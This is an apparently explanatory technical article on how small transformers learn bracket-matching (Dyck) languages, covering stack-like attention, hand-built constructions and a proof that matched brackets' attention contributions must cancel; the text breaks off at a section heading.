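# Multiple solutions in transformers trained on bracket-matching (Dyck) languages

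## The bracket task and the models trained on it

A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings over some number of bracket types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". Researchers train small transformers, the family of neural networks behind current language models, on these strings because anyone can work out by hand how a string may continue. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers from different random starting points and compared their attention patterns, which are the weights each position in a string gives to itself and earlier positions. Every model picked the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. In some models, positions tended to give more weight to themselves, while in others with the same training setup they tended to give more weight to the start of the string. A textbook parser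 does neither, since it tracks the most recent bracket still open. Two models can therefore agree on nearly every answer and have very different attention patterns, and it is not obvious what either pattern reveals about how the model finds its answer.

### Nested brackets and a limit on depth

The textbook parser uses a stack. It reads from left to right, puts each opening bracket on top of the stack, and removes the top bracket whenever a closing bracket arrives. If the two have different types, the string is invalid. The depth after a token is the height of the stack, which equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives the example "([{}])", which has depths 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. An opening bracket counts towards its own depth and a closing bracket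 does not, so a closing bracket is always one level shallower than its partner. The bracket on top of the stack is the last open bracket, and the next closing bracket must match its type regardless of what else the string contains.

An ordinary Dyck language with k bracket types sets no limit on how many brackets can be open at once. The bounded version, Dyck(k, D), allows at most D. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues introduced it for an older family of networks in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020), motivated by the nesting found in human language. In "the laws that the senator who the lobbyists pay supports are popular", three subjects appear before any of their verbs, and the verbs then follow in reverse order: "pay" for the lobbyists, "supports" for the senator, "are" for the laws. With round brackets for plural subjects and square ones for singular,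 the sentence becomes "( [ ( ) ] )". A bound makes sense because such sentences are close to unreadable, and according to the studies that Hewitt and colleagues cite, this kind of nesting rarely goes deeper than three levels in real language. Matching brackets can still be far apart in the bounded version, because one bracket can stay open while any number of shallow pairs open and close after it.

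Bracket matching is relevant to grammar because every context-free language (the standard formal model of recursive grammar) can be derived from some Dyck language by simple operations, as Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a transformer in which each attention head reads from a single position cannot recognise Dyck strings of unlimited depth, even with one bracket type. His result partly motivated *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021), which applied the bounded-depth version of the task to transformers and proved that this limitation disappears when depth is bounded.

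But the bound leaves only finitely many possible piles. Dyck(2, 4), the language in the main experiments of Wen and colleagues, has just 31, counting the empty one, so a network could in principle treat the task as a table of 31 cases. This is less of a concern for larger languages such as Dyck(20, 10), which Sharma and colleagues use and which allows about eleven trillion piles. Hewitt and colleagues also found that their recurrent networks closed brackets with an error below one in ten thousand, even in languages where training had covered only a small fraction of the piles.

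### Two prefixes that differ in one token

A prefix is the beginning of a valid string, possibly with some brackets still open. Two short ones are enough to work through most of the arguments about these models:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prefix that needs "]" | [ | ( | ( | ) | ) |
| A prefix that needs ")" | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) |
| Depth after the token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

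The prefixes "[ ( )" and "( ( )" each leave only their first bracket open, so the next closing bracket must be "]" after "[ ( )" and ")" after "( ( )". A model that only counts depth cannot tell the prefixes apart, because their depths agree at every position. A model that sees only the last two tokens cannot tell them apart either, because both prefixes end in "( )". The rule "close with whatever type closed last" works for "( ( )" but fails for "[ ( )", so success on one prefix alone is weak evidence that a model has learned to match brackets.

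### Training on the next token

Wen and colleagues define their training strings by a random process. The next bracket must be an opening one at depth 0, where no brackets are open, and a closing one at the maximum depth D. At depths in between, it opens with probability q and closes with probability 1 − q. Each opening bracket is equally likely to be any of the k types, and each closing bracket must match the type of the last unclosed one. In the main experiments, k is 2, D is 4, q is 0.5, and the strings are shorter than 28 tokens.

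With these settings, the correct prediction after "[ ( )" is "]" with probability 1/2, and "(" or "[" with probability 1/4 each, while ")" is impossible. After "( ( )", the correct prediction is ")" with probability 1/2, and "(" or "[" with probability 1/4 each, while "]" is impossible.

The models learn these probabilities through next-token prediction. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a loss function penalises the gap between this output and the actual next token. In an example from the slides of Wen and colleagues, the prefix is "( [ ] (" and the next token is ")". The model gives 0.4 to ")", 0.3 to "[", 0.2 to "(" and 0.1 to tokens that would make the string invalid. Training on this example raises the 0.4. Over many strings, a model that reproduces the true probabilities has the lowest average loss.

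The task could instead be to classify finished strings as valid or invalid. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) argues against this because classification needs invalid examples, and it is difficult to choose them so that no shortcut separates them from the valid ones. Next-token prediction needs only valid strings, and it loses no information about validity, because a string is valid exactly when each of its tokens is legal at its position.

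No model can predict whether a random choice will open or close a bracket, or which type an opening bracket will have, so accuracy over all tokens would depend partly on chance. Wen and colleagues measure accuracy only where the next token is a closing bracket, because only one type of closing bracket is correct there. Yao and colleagues do the same and call closing brackets "the major challenge" of the task.

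Even among closing brackets, many are easy to predict. Directly after "(", the only legal closing bracket is ")", so the model needs only the token it has just read. A model could therefore score 97% overall and still do noticeably worse on distant pairs. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues report a separate figure for pairs at least ten positions apart (their base models reach 98.2% to 100%), and Hewitt and colleagues measure accuracy at each distance before averaging.

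### From tokens to a prediction

The typical model in this literature has two layers with one attention head in each. Given the input "[ ( )", the model first adds a start token at the front. An embedding step then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 50 numbers in the main experiments of Wen and colleagues. Many models also add information about the token's position at this step, but some do not.

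Attention comes next. From its current vector x, each position computes three new ones by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query (matrix W_Q), a key (W_K) and a value (W_V). The score between position i and position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. A mask rules out later positions, so the fifth bracket can read from the start token, from the four brackets before it and from itself. An operation called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

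$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,W_V x_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big((W_K x_j)^\top W_Q x_i\big)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp\!\big((W_K x_l)^\top W_Q x_i\big)}$$

The weights α for all pairs of positions make up the attention pattern. The fifth bracket has six weights, one for each visible token. Stack-like attention, the pattern expected from the textbook parser, puts nearly all the weight on the most recent bracket still open, which here is the first bracket of the string. Uniform attention gives each visible token a weight of one sixth.

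LayerNorm then subtracts the mean of the summed vector's entries from each entry and rescales the result to a fixed length. For example, the vector (5, 1) has mean 3, so it becomes (2, −2), or roughly (0.71, −0.71) after rescaling to length one. The vector (50, 10) gives the same result. LayerNorm therefore discards the overall size of the sum and keeps only the direction that remains after the mean is subtracted. (Wen and colleagues also allow a version with a floor, which leaves very short vectors short.) A residual connection then adds back x, the vector with which the position entered the layer, and a small feed-forward network processes the total at each position separately. The second layer repeats these steps with its own matrices. A final linear map turns the vector at the last position into a prediction for the next token.

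In the standard GPT layer, as Wen and colleagues write it, the residual connection comes before LayerNorm. They prefer the order above because it makes the theory neater. They report that models built this way also exceed 97% accuracy and have attention patterns that are just as hard to interpret.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so in the two example prefixes, the type of the first bracket must reach the fifth position through attention in the first layer, the second, or both. Even a weight of one sixth on the first bracket can make the weighted sum for "[ ( )" differ from the sum for "( ( )", and later steps can enlarge a small difference. However, the other tokens also contribute to the sum and could obscure this difference. The balance condition of Wen and colleagues states when the contributions of matched brackets cancel and therefore don't obscure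 it.

### Three ways for two trained models to differ

Two models can have different weights and still have identical attention patterns and outputs. For example, applying the same rotation to all queries and keys can change every entry of W_Q and W_K but leaves every dot product the same. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint, lists other such changes for a two-layer transformer trained on three bracket types, such as reordering the neurons of the feed-forward network, or doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. Models that differ only in these ways are the same "in every observable sense". McCann also claims that a single rotation largely aligns the internal vectors of models that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training. Their attention patterns could still differ, because two models with matching vectors can have different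 query and key matrices.

Models can also differ in attention but agree in output. On the example prefixes, the fifth position might attend almost entirely to the first bracket in one model and spread its attention evenly in another, and both models could still predict "]" for one prefix and ")" for the other. The seeds that Wen and colleagues compared come close to this case but do not quite reach it, because models with equal accuracy can still give different outputs. Two models that are each right on 97% of closing brackets may disagree on up to 6% of them.

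Finally, models that agree on every familiar input can differ on new ones. After "[ ( )" followed by two hundred copies of "()", the next closing bracket must still be "]", but a model trained only on short strings may no longer predict it. Yao and colleagues saw such a split when they trained transformers on Dyck(8, 10) with three position encodings. With at least two layers, all three versions were nearly perfect on strings of up to 700 tokens, the lengths they had trained on. On strings of 701 to 1,400 tokens, only the version that encodes position as a single fixed fraction stayed nearly perfect. The difference in position encoding explains that split. Wen and colleagues tested their own models on prefixes of 400 to 500 tokens, around 16 times the training length, and found that accuracy after standard training was "far from optimal".

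## The stack-like attention pattern and where it comes from

The formal version of the textbook parser is a pushdown automaton, a machine that follows a fixed set of rules and has a stack as its memory. On the five-bracket prefix "[ ( )", it pushes three brackets and then pops two:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | [ | ( | ( | ) | ) |
| Stack after the token | [ | [ ( | [ ( ( | [ ( | [ |
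| Position of the last open bracket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A transformer has no stack, but its attention can reach every earlier bracket, so it could imitate the automaton by attending to whichever bracket would be on top. An opening bracket would attend to itself, because it has just gone onto the stack. A closing bracket would attend to the bracket directly underneath its partner, because the partner has left the stack and no longer affects what may come next. The fourth token, for example, closes the third, so it would attend to the second. When no bracket is open, a position would attend to the start token, which stands in for the empty stack.

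In the stack-like attention pattern, each position attends to the last unclosed bracket. The prefixes "( ( )" and "[ ( )" have their last unclosed bracket in the same place at every step, so a perfectly stack-like model has identical attention patterns on both, even though the first needs ")" to close that bracket and the second needs "]". An attention map can therefore show that a model attends to the right position without showing that it uses the bracket type it finds there.

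### Models with and without a start token

Early evidence that training can produce this pattern comes from Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* They trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer on Dyck languages with one to four bracket types and no limit on depth. They trained one version of the model with a start token at the front of every string and one without. Training strings had 2 to 50 tokens, and test strings had 76 to 126.

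A string counted as correct only if the model gave the full set of legal next brackets at every position. One mistake in 126 positions fails the whole string, so these figures are not comparable with the 97% that Wen and colleagues report for single closing brackets. The last column gives the results for LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward.

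| Bracket types | Test length | Transformer, no start token | Transformer, start token | LSTM, no start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76–100 | 14.5% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 102–126 | about 0% | 58.8% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 76–100 | 32.6% | 93.2% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 102–126 | 5.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| 4 | 76–100 | 42.9% | 93.8% | 78.9% |
| 4 | 102–126 | 9.1% | 72.4% | 60.2% |

The start token also helped the transformer handle deeper nesting. With two bracket types, the transformer without it was correct about 38% of the time at depth 10 and failed completely beyond depth 20. With the token, accuracy fell from about 94% at depth 10 to about 72% at depth 20. LSTMs gained nothing from the token and usually did slightly worse with it.

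Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the second layer's attention with a stack. They called a model compatible with a stack on a given string if, for every closing bracket that didn't empty the stack, at least one of the four heads gave its highest weight to the last open bracket. A single exception is enough to fail this test, but the highest weight need not be large, and the other three heads can have any pattern.

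The models with a start token passed on all strings of familiar length and on most longer ones. For example, on the string "([([])])", the third head of the two-type model matched the automaton, and the string's final bracket attended to the start token. The two-type model without a start token almost never passed, even on strings of 40 to 50 tokens, where its accuracy was close to perfect. The experiment that provided evidence for stack-like attention therefore also produced a model that handled familiar lengths without it.

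For the models with a start token, accuracy and compatibility correlated at about 0.9 or higher across lengths of 50 to 100. We would expect this if the models relied on stack-like attention. However, both measures fall as strings get longer, so they could correlate even if neither depended on the other.

The small number of models is a bigger limitation. The stack-like maps come from one model trained on two bracket types and one trained on four, and Ebrahimi and colleagues report no repeated runs with other seeds. Two models provide very little evidence of how often the pattern occurs, though they can show that it does occur. The same architecture did not show the pattern for one bracket type, where counting is enough and there is no need to find a particular earlier bracket.

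### Why the start token matters

In these models, every "(" enters the first layer as the same vector, with no information about its position. Both versions spread their first-layer attention almost evenly over the preceding brackets. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, so the result is the same after "(", "((" and "(((", even though the depth differs. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw this in the four-type model without a start token, where the vectors entering the second layer for the string "((()))" were nearly or exactly parallel, except for the last one.

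When the average includes a start token, that token's share is a half after one opening bracket, a third after two and a quarter after three. The three brackets now have different vectors, so the second layer can tell them apart. Wen and colleagues show more generally that without a start token, uniform attention gives the same output for a prefix and for that prefix written twice. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) proves that a transformer with a start token and a mask on later positions can compute position and depth without a position encoding.

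### Counting depth and then matching it

A transformer that knows the depth at every position can find the last open bracket with one more step of attention. Yao and colleagues used this idea to prove that a two-layer transformer with hand-chosen weights can generate Dyck(k, D) for any number of bracket types and any depth limit. Here, a model generates a language if it gives every token in a valid string at least some fixed probability, and gives at least one token in any invalid string less than that. The model does not have to match the exact probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 in the training distribution of Wen and colleagues.

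Each token starts as a short vector. It contains a binary code for the bracket type, a bit o that is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, the position i divided by the string length n, and two empty slots for the depth.

One head in the first layer attends uniformly, with a value of +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, so its output at position i is the depth divided by i. For three opening brackets followed by two closing ones, not counting the start token, the outputs are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The first three are equal although the depths are 1, 2 and 3, the same ambiguity that affected the models without a start token. To remove it, the construction also needs 1/i, which can come from another head or from the position encoding.

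The feed-forward network then combines the two numbers and uses LayerNorm to get rid of the division by i. With d for the depth at position i, the step is

$$\left(\frac{D+2-d}{i},\ \frac{d}{i}\right)\ \longmapsto\ (\cos\theta_d,\ \sin\theta_d),\qquad \theta_d=\arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}$$

Suppose D is 4. Position 1 gives the pair (5, 1) and position 5 gives (1, 0.2). Both point in the same direction, so rescaling turns both into roughly (0.98, 0.20). The network also includes the negative of each number, so the mean is zero and LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean has no effect. Each depth now has its own direction, wherever it occurs in the string.

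The second layer compares these directions. Position i gives position j the score

$$s_{ij}=20D^2\,(\mathbf d_i\cdot\mathbf d_j)+\frac{j}{n}+2o_j$$

where the two bold vectors are the depth directions from the first layer. Their dot product is 1 when the depths agree and smaller by more than 1/(10D²) when they differ, so a difference in depth costs more than 2 points. The last term adds 2 points for opening brackets, and the middle term favours the most recent candidate. The highest score therefore goes to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. That bracket must still be open, because closing it would have taken the string to a lower depth, and returning to the current depth would have required a newer opening bracket.

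For the example prefix, with n set to 5, the numbers are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | [ | ( | ( | ) | ) |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Depth direction | (0.98, 0.20) | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.98, 0.20) |
| Score from position 5 | 322.2 | 311.1 | 268.9 | 309.5 | 321.0 |

Position 1 receives the most attention, and the value vector copies its bracket type to position 5. The second feed-forward network then allows "]" as the only closing bracket, and either opening bracket because the depth is below 4. For "( ( )", the scores are unchanged because they don't depend on bracket type, but the retrieved type is now round, so the network allows ")" instead of "]".

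Yao and colleagues call this a soft-attention network, but its second layer uses hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score. Ordinary softmax would give position 1 only about 77% of the weight here, because position 5's score is only 1.2 lower. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough constant would bring softmax arbitrarily close to hard attention. The constant has to grow with the string's length n, because the scores of two opening brackets at the same depth can differ by as little as 2/n.

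The construction needs O(log k) numbers per token in each layer. For example, k = 20 bracket types take five binary digits, and the other entries add a fixed amount. This count does not depend on the depth limit D. A recurrent network needs memory proportional to D log k because it has to carry the whole stack forward, whereas a transformer can look up an earlier bracket when necessary. However, each number in the transformer needs a precision of about log n bits, and attention has to compare every pair of positions.

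Yao and colleagues say that their construction explains the attention maps that Ebrahimi and colleagues found. The maps fit the construction well, with nearly uniform attention in the first layer of the trained models and nearly hard attention in the second. The pattern is less regular at greater depths, and Yao and colleagues suggest this is because the mapping from depth to direction is hard to learn when depth has no limit. But the maps show only where the heads attend, so the trained models could encode depth in some other way, or encode something else that happens to pick out the same bracket.

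In the paper's own training runs, on languages with 2 to 128 bracket types and depth limits from 3 to 15, two-layer transformers got over 99.9% of closing brackets right at lengths seen in training and over 94% on longer strings. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model counts depth by the method in the proof.

### Removing matched pairs instead

Yao and colleagues built a second network for the same language. It has D + 1 layers, uses hard attention throughout, and classifies complete strings as valid or invalid. It removes matched pairs from the inside out instead of computing depth.

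In each of the first D layers, every token attends to itself and to the nearest unmatched token on each side. When a token attends to its left, position j scores j/n − m, where m is 1 if the token at j already has a partner and 0 otherwise. This penalty outweighs any difference in j/n, so the nearest unmatched token always scores highest. The feed-forward network then compares each opening bracket with the unmatched token found on its right, and each closing bracket with the one found on its left. It marks an opening and a closing bracket as matched if they have the same type and records an error if they do not. The final layer accepts the string if every bracket has a partner and there are no errors.

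On "[ ( ) ]", the first layer pairs tokens 3 and 4, the second pairs tokens 2 and 5, and the third pairs tokens 1 and 6. At the fifth token, the left-looking head attends to token 4 in the first layer, token 2 in the second and token 1 in the third. In the depth-matching network, the fifth token attends directly to token 1. Someone who knew only the depth-matching design might conclude from the first two layers that this network had failed to find the last open bracket.

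Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, work through the case of one bracket type and a depth limit of two. Each token has an "active bit" that starts at 1 and drops to 0 when the token is matched. In "(())(()())", the first round matches the three innermost pairs and leaves "()()", and the second round matches the rest. The network accepts a string exactly when all the active bits end at 0. For k types and depth D, Yang and colleagues repeat the matching round D times and also compare bracket types. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) tests a method for verifying hand-built transformers on the depth-two network.

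Yao and colleagues' two networks both process Dyck(k, D) correctly but in different ways, so a proof that transformers can process the language does not establish how any particular transformer does it. However, the network that removes pairs needs more layers than the other and requires tokens to attend to later tokens, which the mask in a next-token model prevents. Their adaptation of this network for next-token prediction still has heads that attend to later tokens. The two networks therefore do not show whether a masked two-layer transformer can solve the task in more than one way. Wen and colleagues prove that it can, and that some of the solutions are not stack-like.

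### What a construction can and cannot establish

The depth-matching construction proves that a transformer with stack-like attention can solve the task, but weights chosen by hand can't prove that ordinary training produces such a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, come somewhat closer to showing this. They wrote Dyck programs in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the steps of a transformer, and showed that a transformer can learn to mimic a RASP solution. But learning to mimic a known solution is easier than arriving at it from next-token prediction alone.

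The attention maps of Ebrahimi and colleagues support the second claim in two trained models. Wen and colleagues later trained many more models and found that most were not stack-like. In 2026, Sharma and colleagues found models that do attend to the last open bracket and depend on it.

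## Why matched brackets must cancel

Yao and colleagues showed that a hand-built transformer can solve the bracket task by attending to the last open bracket. To find out whether a transformer has to work this way, Wen and colleagues worked out what all perfect solutions within a certain class of models have in common. In the prefix "[(())", both round pairs have closed, so they don't affect which bracket may come next. But softmax gives every visible token some weight, so these four brackets still contribute to the weighted sum at the last position. Theorem 1 of Wen and colleagues implies that in a perfect model, the contributions of the two brackets in each pair must cancel.

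This is the necessity half of the theorem. The other half is a construction that turns suitable attention scores into a perfect model.

### Which models the theorem covers

The theorem covers two-layer transformers that apply LayerNorm directly to the output of attention and add the residual connection afterwards. It assumes a minimal first layer, meaning that the first layer's output at a token depends only on the token itself ("(", ")", "[" or "]") and its depth.

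In Dyck(2, 4), this means that the second layer receives at most 17 different vectors, however long the string is. Eight are for opening brackets, which come in two types and four depths, eight are for closing brackets, which come in the same two types and have depths from 0 to 3, and one is for the start token. Wen and colleagues cite the depth-counting layer of Yao and colleagues as an example of such a first layer, though it is strictly minimal only without the entry that stores each token's position.

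The model must also predict optimally under squared loss, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with a 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. On average, the true probabilities minimise both this loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, so the choice of squared loss makes little difference here. Requiring the model to be optimal at every length is a much stronger condition, because the same weights must predict optimally on strings of ten tokens and of ten million.

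Finally, no token's value vector may vanish, and some part of it must remain after LayerNorm subtracts the mean.

### The balance condition

Let S(x, q) be the second-layer score that a position with vector q gives to a token with vector x. In the notation of the attention formula, this is

$$S(\mathbf x,\mathbf q)=(W_K\mathbf x)^\top W_Q\,\mathbf q$$

Now take an opening bracket of type t at depth d and its partner, which has depth d − 1. The balance condition is

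$$\big(\mathbf x^{\text{open}}_{t,d}-\mathbf x^{\text{close}}_{t,d-1}\big)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(\mathbf q-\mathbf q')=0$$

for every type t, every depth d from 1 to D, and every two closing brackets q and q′. Multiplying out gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

$$S(\mathbf x^{\text{open}},\mathbf q)-S(\mathbf x^{\text{close}},\mathbf q)=S(\mathbf x^{\text{open}},\mathbf q')-S(\mathbf x^{\text{close}},\mathbf q')$$

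The score gap between an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them, though the scores themselves can vary.

Equal gaps matter for cancelling because a token has the same value vector for every later position, while its weight can differ from one position to the next. Suppose an opening bracket has the value vector (0, 1) and its partner has (0, −2). They cancel only if the opening bracket gets twice as much weight. The table shows three closing brackets that attend to this pair. The weights are exponentials of the scores, before softmax divides them by their total.

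| Attending bracket | Weight on opening bracket | Weight on partner | Score gap | Sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.69 | (0, 0) |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 | (0, 0) |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, −1) |

The pair matters much more for A than for B, but it cancels for both because the gap is the same (0.69, the natural logarithm of 2). It does not cancel for C. Changing the partner's value vector to (0, −1) would make the pair cancel for C, but it would then no longer cancel for A and B. The pair can cancel for all three only if they have the same gap.

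For matched brackets to cancel, the gaps must be equal, and the value vectors must point in opposite directions and have the right lengths. If both value vectors were (0, 1), no positive weights could make them cancel.

The condition only weakly constrains where attention goes. In Dyck(2, 4), six kinds of closing bracket leave something open (two types at depths 1 to 3), and each can assign 17 different scores, for a total of 102. For each of the eight kinds of matched pair, the six gaps must agree, which takes five equations. The 102 scores therefore have to satisfy only 40 equations, none of which requires the last open bracket to get the highest score. In their slides, Wen and colleagues call balance "a very weak constraint on the attention patterns".

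### Inserting more and more pairs

Wen and colleagues took the idea for their proof from the pumping lemma, a standard result about regular languages, which are those that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. If the machine accepts a string with more tokens than it has states, it must enter some state twice while reading the string. The tokens between the two visits return it to the same state, so it will still accept the string if they are repeated any number of times.

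Dyck(k, D) is a regular language because the depth limit allows only finitely many different stacks of open brackets. A matched pair is the simplest substring to repeat, since it leaves the stack unchanged.

We can insert n copies of "()" directly after the first bracket of each of the prefixes "[(())" and "((())". With three copies, "[(())" becomes "[()()()(())". For any n, the next closing bracket must be "]" for the first prefix and ")" for the second.

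The insertion does not change the type or depth of any of the original tokens. With a minimal first layer, their vectors therefore stay the same too. The last token keeps its vector, so it gives each original token the same score as before. Each inserted pair also adds exactly the same amount to the sum as every other inserted pair. Before softmax divides by the total weight, the sum at the last position is

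$$\mathbf v+n\,\mathbf r,\qquad \mathbf r=e^{S(\mathbf x^{\text{open}},\mathbf q)}\,\mathbf u^{\text{open}}+e^{S(\mathbf x^{\text{close}},\mathbf q)}\,\mathbf u^{\text{close}}$$

Here v is the contribution of the original tokens, r is the residue that one inserted pair leaves, and the two vectors u are the mean-subtracted value vectors of the inserted brackets. We can ignore the division by the total weight because the LayerNorm that follows discards the overall size of the sum.

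If the residue r is not zero, nr becomes much larger than v as n grows, and the normalized sum approaches the direction of r. The two prefixes have different vectors v, because their first brackets differ, but they have the same r. The residual connection adds the same vector in both cases, because both prefixes end in the same token at the same depth. The final feed-forward network therefore receives almost identical inputs. Since its weights are fixed and its output changes continuously with its input, it must make almost identical predictions.

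But the correct predictions do not get closer together. After one prefix, the correct probabilities are 1/2 for "]" and 0 for ")", and after the other they are reversed. Once n is large enough, the model must be wrong on at least one of them, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal at every length. So r must be zero.

The balance condition follows in one more step. If r is zero, the two contributions are opposite vectors of the same length. Comparing their lengths gives

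$$e^{S(\mathbf x^{\text{open}},\mathbf q)-S(\mathbf x^{\text{close}},\mathbf q)}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf u^{\text{close}}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf u^{\text{open}}\rVert}$$

The left side contains the score gap. The right side depends only on the pair, not on the closing bracket q that attends to it, so the gap must be the same for every q. This step divides by the length of a value vector, so the theorem assumes that no value vector is zero.

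The example covers one kind of inserted pair and one kind of final token. For the general proof, Wen and colleagues take a prefix that ends in a closing bracket at depth 1 or more and contains brackets at all depths, so that every kind of pair fits somewhere. The prefix "[(())" meets this requirement for a depth limit of 4. For example, a pair that opens at depth 4 fits right after the third bracket.

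The argument applies only to prefixes that end in a closing bracket and still have a bracket open, because only then must the model get the last open bracket's type from an earlier position. If the prefix ends in an opening bracket, that bracket is the last open one, and the residual connection carries its type forward whatever attention adds. At depth 0, no bracket is open, so the model has no type to retrieve.

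### A numerical illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a small residue can dominate the sum. Suppose the original tokens contribute (1, 0) for "[(())" and (−1, 0) for "((())", and each inserted pair leaves a residue of (0, 0.1). LayerNorm has already subtracted the mean from these coordinates, so it only has to rescale each sum to length one.

| Inserted pairs | Sums before rescaling | Outputs after rescaling | Distance between outputs |
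|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 2 |
| 10 | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| 100 | (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | (0.10, 1.00) and (−0.10, 1.00) | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | (1, 100) and (−1, 100) | (0.01, 1.00) and (−0.01, 1.00) | 0.02 |

The first coordinate encodes the type of the open bracket. Before rescaling, it is as large with 1,000 matched pairs as with none. It shrinks only because LayerNorm rescales the whole vector, including the accumulated residue, to length one.

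A feed-forward network can magnify a distance as small as 0.02. The two correct predictions are about 0.71 apart, so a network that magnifies distances by at most a factor of 100 needs inputs at least 0.0071 apart. The inputs become closer than that at about 2,800 pairs. A network with a larger factor could handle more pairs, but every fixed network has some limit.

A smaller residue only delays the failure. If each pair left (0, 0.001) instead of (0, 0.1), the distance would fall to 0.20 after 10,000 pairs instead of 100. Only a residue of exactly zero keeps the distance at 2 for any number of pairs.

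Cancellation would be much less useful without LayerNorm. With 1,000 inserted pairs, the last token can see 2,006 tokens, including the start token and itself. Under uniform attention, the first bracket gets a weight of 1/2,006, so its contribution is tiny even if every pair cancels perfectly. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019; journal version 2020) shows more generally that, with softmax attention, changing a single earlier token in a string of length n changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n. A recurrent network has no such limit, because one token can change its state completely even in a very long string.

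Hahn's result relies on the assumption that no step of the transformer can magnify differences by more than a fixed factor. Yao and colleagues point out that LayerNorm can break this assumption, because it can magnify them by a factor that grows in proportion to n. For example, if the sum is (1, 0) divided by 2,006, LayerNorm turns it back into (1, 0). But LayerNorm rescales the whole sum, so it cannot enlarge the trace of the open bracket without also enlarging the residue. For long strings, the model therefore needs both LayerNorm and cancellation.

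### How much depends on the assumptions

This is why the position of LayerNorm matters. Wen and colleagues report that a similar necessity result holds for the standard GPT order, in which the residual connection comes first, but that balance no longer guarantees that a perfect model exists. Softmax still shrinks the open bracket's contribution as the string gets longer, while the token's own vector stays the same size. In general, that vector comes to dominate the total, and the information about the open bracket's type fades even if every pair cancels. A floor in LayerNorm causes a similar problem, because LayerNorm does not scale a sum below the floor back to full length.

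The theorem also requires optimal predictions at every length, which is far from what happens in training. The strings in Wen and colleagues' main experiments have fewer than 28 tokens, which leaves room for at most ten extra pairs between "[(())" and the next token. With ten extra pairs, the outputs in the illustration are still 1.41 apart, which is easily enough to distinguish them. A model could therefore make nearly perfect predictions on its training strings and still leave a sizeable residue. Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version of the theorem for strings of limited length, which bounds the residue instead of requiring it to be zero.

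The assumption about value vectors excludes some solutions that might otherwise work. With a depth limit of 4, a bracket that opens at depth 4 must close immediately, so the model can read the bracket's type from its own vector, and no later position needs that type. A model could give both brackets of such a pair a value vector of zero, and the pair would then leave no residue whatever its scores were. The gap could therefore differ from one closing bracket to the next, which would violate the balance condition without causing errors.

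The most restrictive assumption is the minimal first layer, which passes on only type and depth. Wen and colleagues argue that it strengthens their broader case, which is that the task has many solutions and so little can be learned about how a model works from an attention pattern alone. Any solution that exists under this restriction also exists among two-layer transformers in general, and they extend this reasoning to larger models.

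This is a good argument that there are many solutions, but not that all of them are balanced, because lifting the restriction can add unbalanced ones. For example, the hand-built network of Yao and colleagues keeps each token's position and uses hard attention in its second layer, so closed pairs get a weight of exactly zero and nothing has to cancel.

That network depends on position. In "()[(())", two opening brackets have depth 1: the "(" at the start, which is already closed, and the "[", which is still open. The network picks the "[" because it is more recent. A second layer that receives only type and depth does not have the information to identify the more recent one. If it favoured square brackets over round ones, it would pick the wrong bracket when "[]" came before "((())". A model with a minimal first layer therefore cannot have stack-like attention on every string. It has to include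 closed brackets in the sum and rely on their partners to cancel them.

Ordinary trained transformers can keep information about position, but they use softmax, which never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the last open bracket scores 10 points higher than every other token. Each of the others then gets about 1/22,000 of its weight. On a string of 30 tokens, their combined weight is negligible, so the model doesn't need cancellation. On a string of 22,000 tokens, the others together get about as much weight as the last open bracket, and they can obscure its type unless their contributions largely cancel.

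## How many attention patterns solve the task

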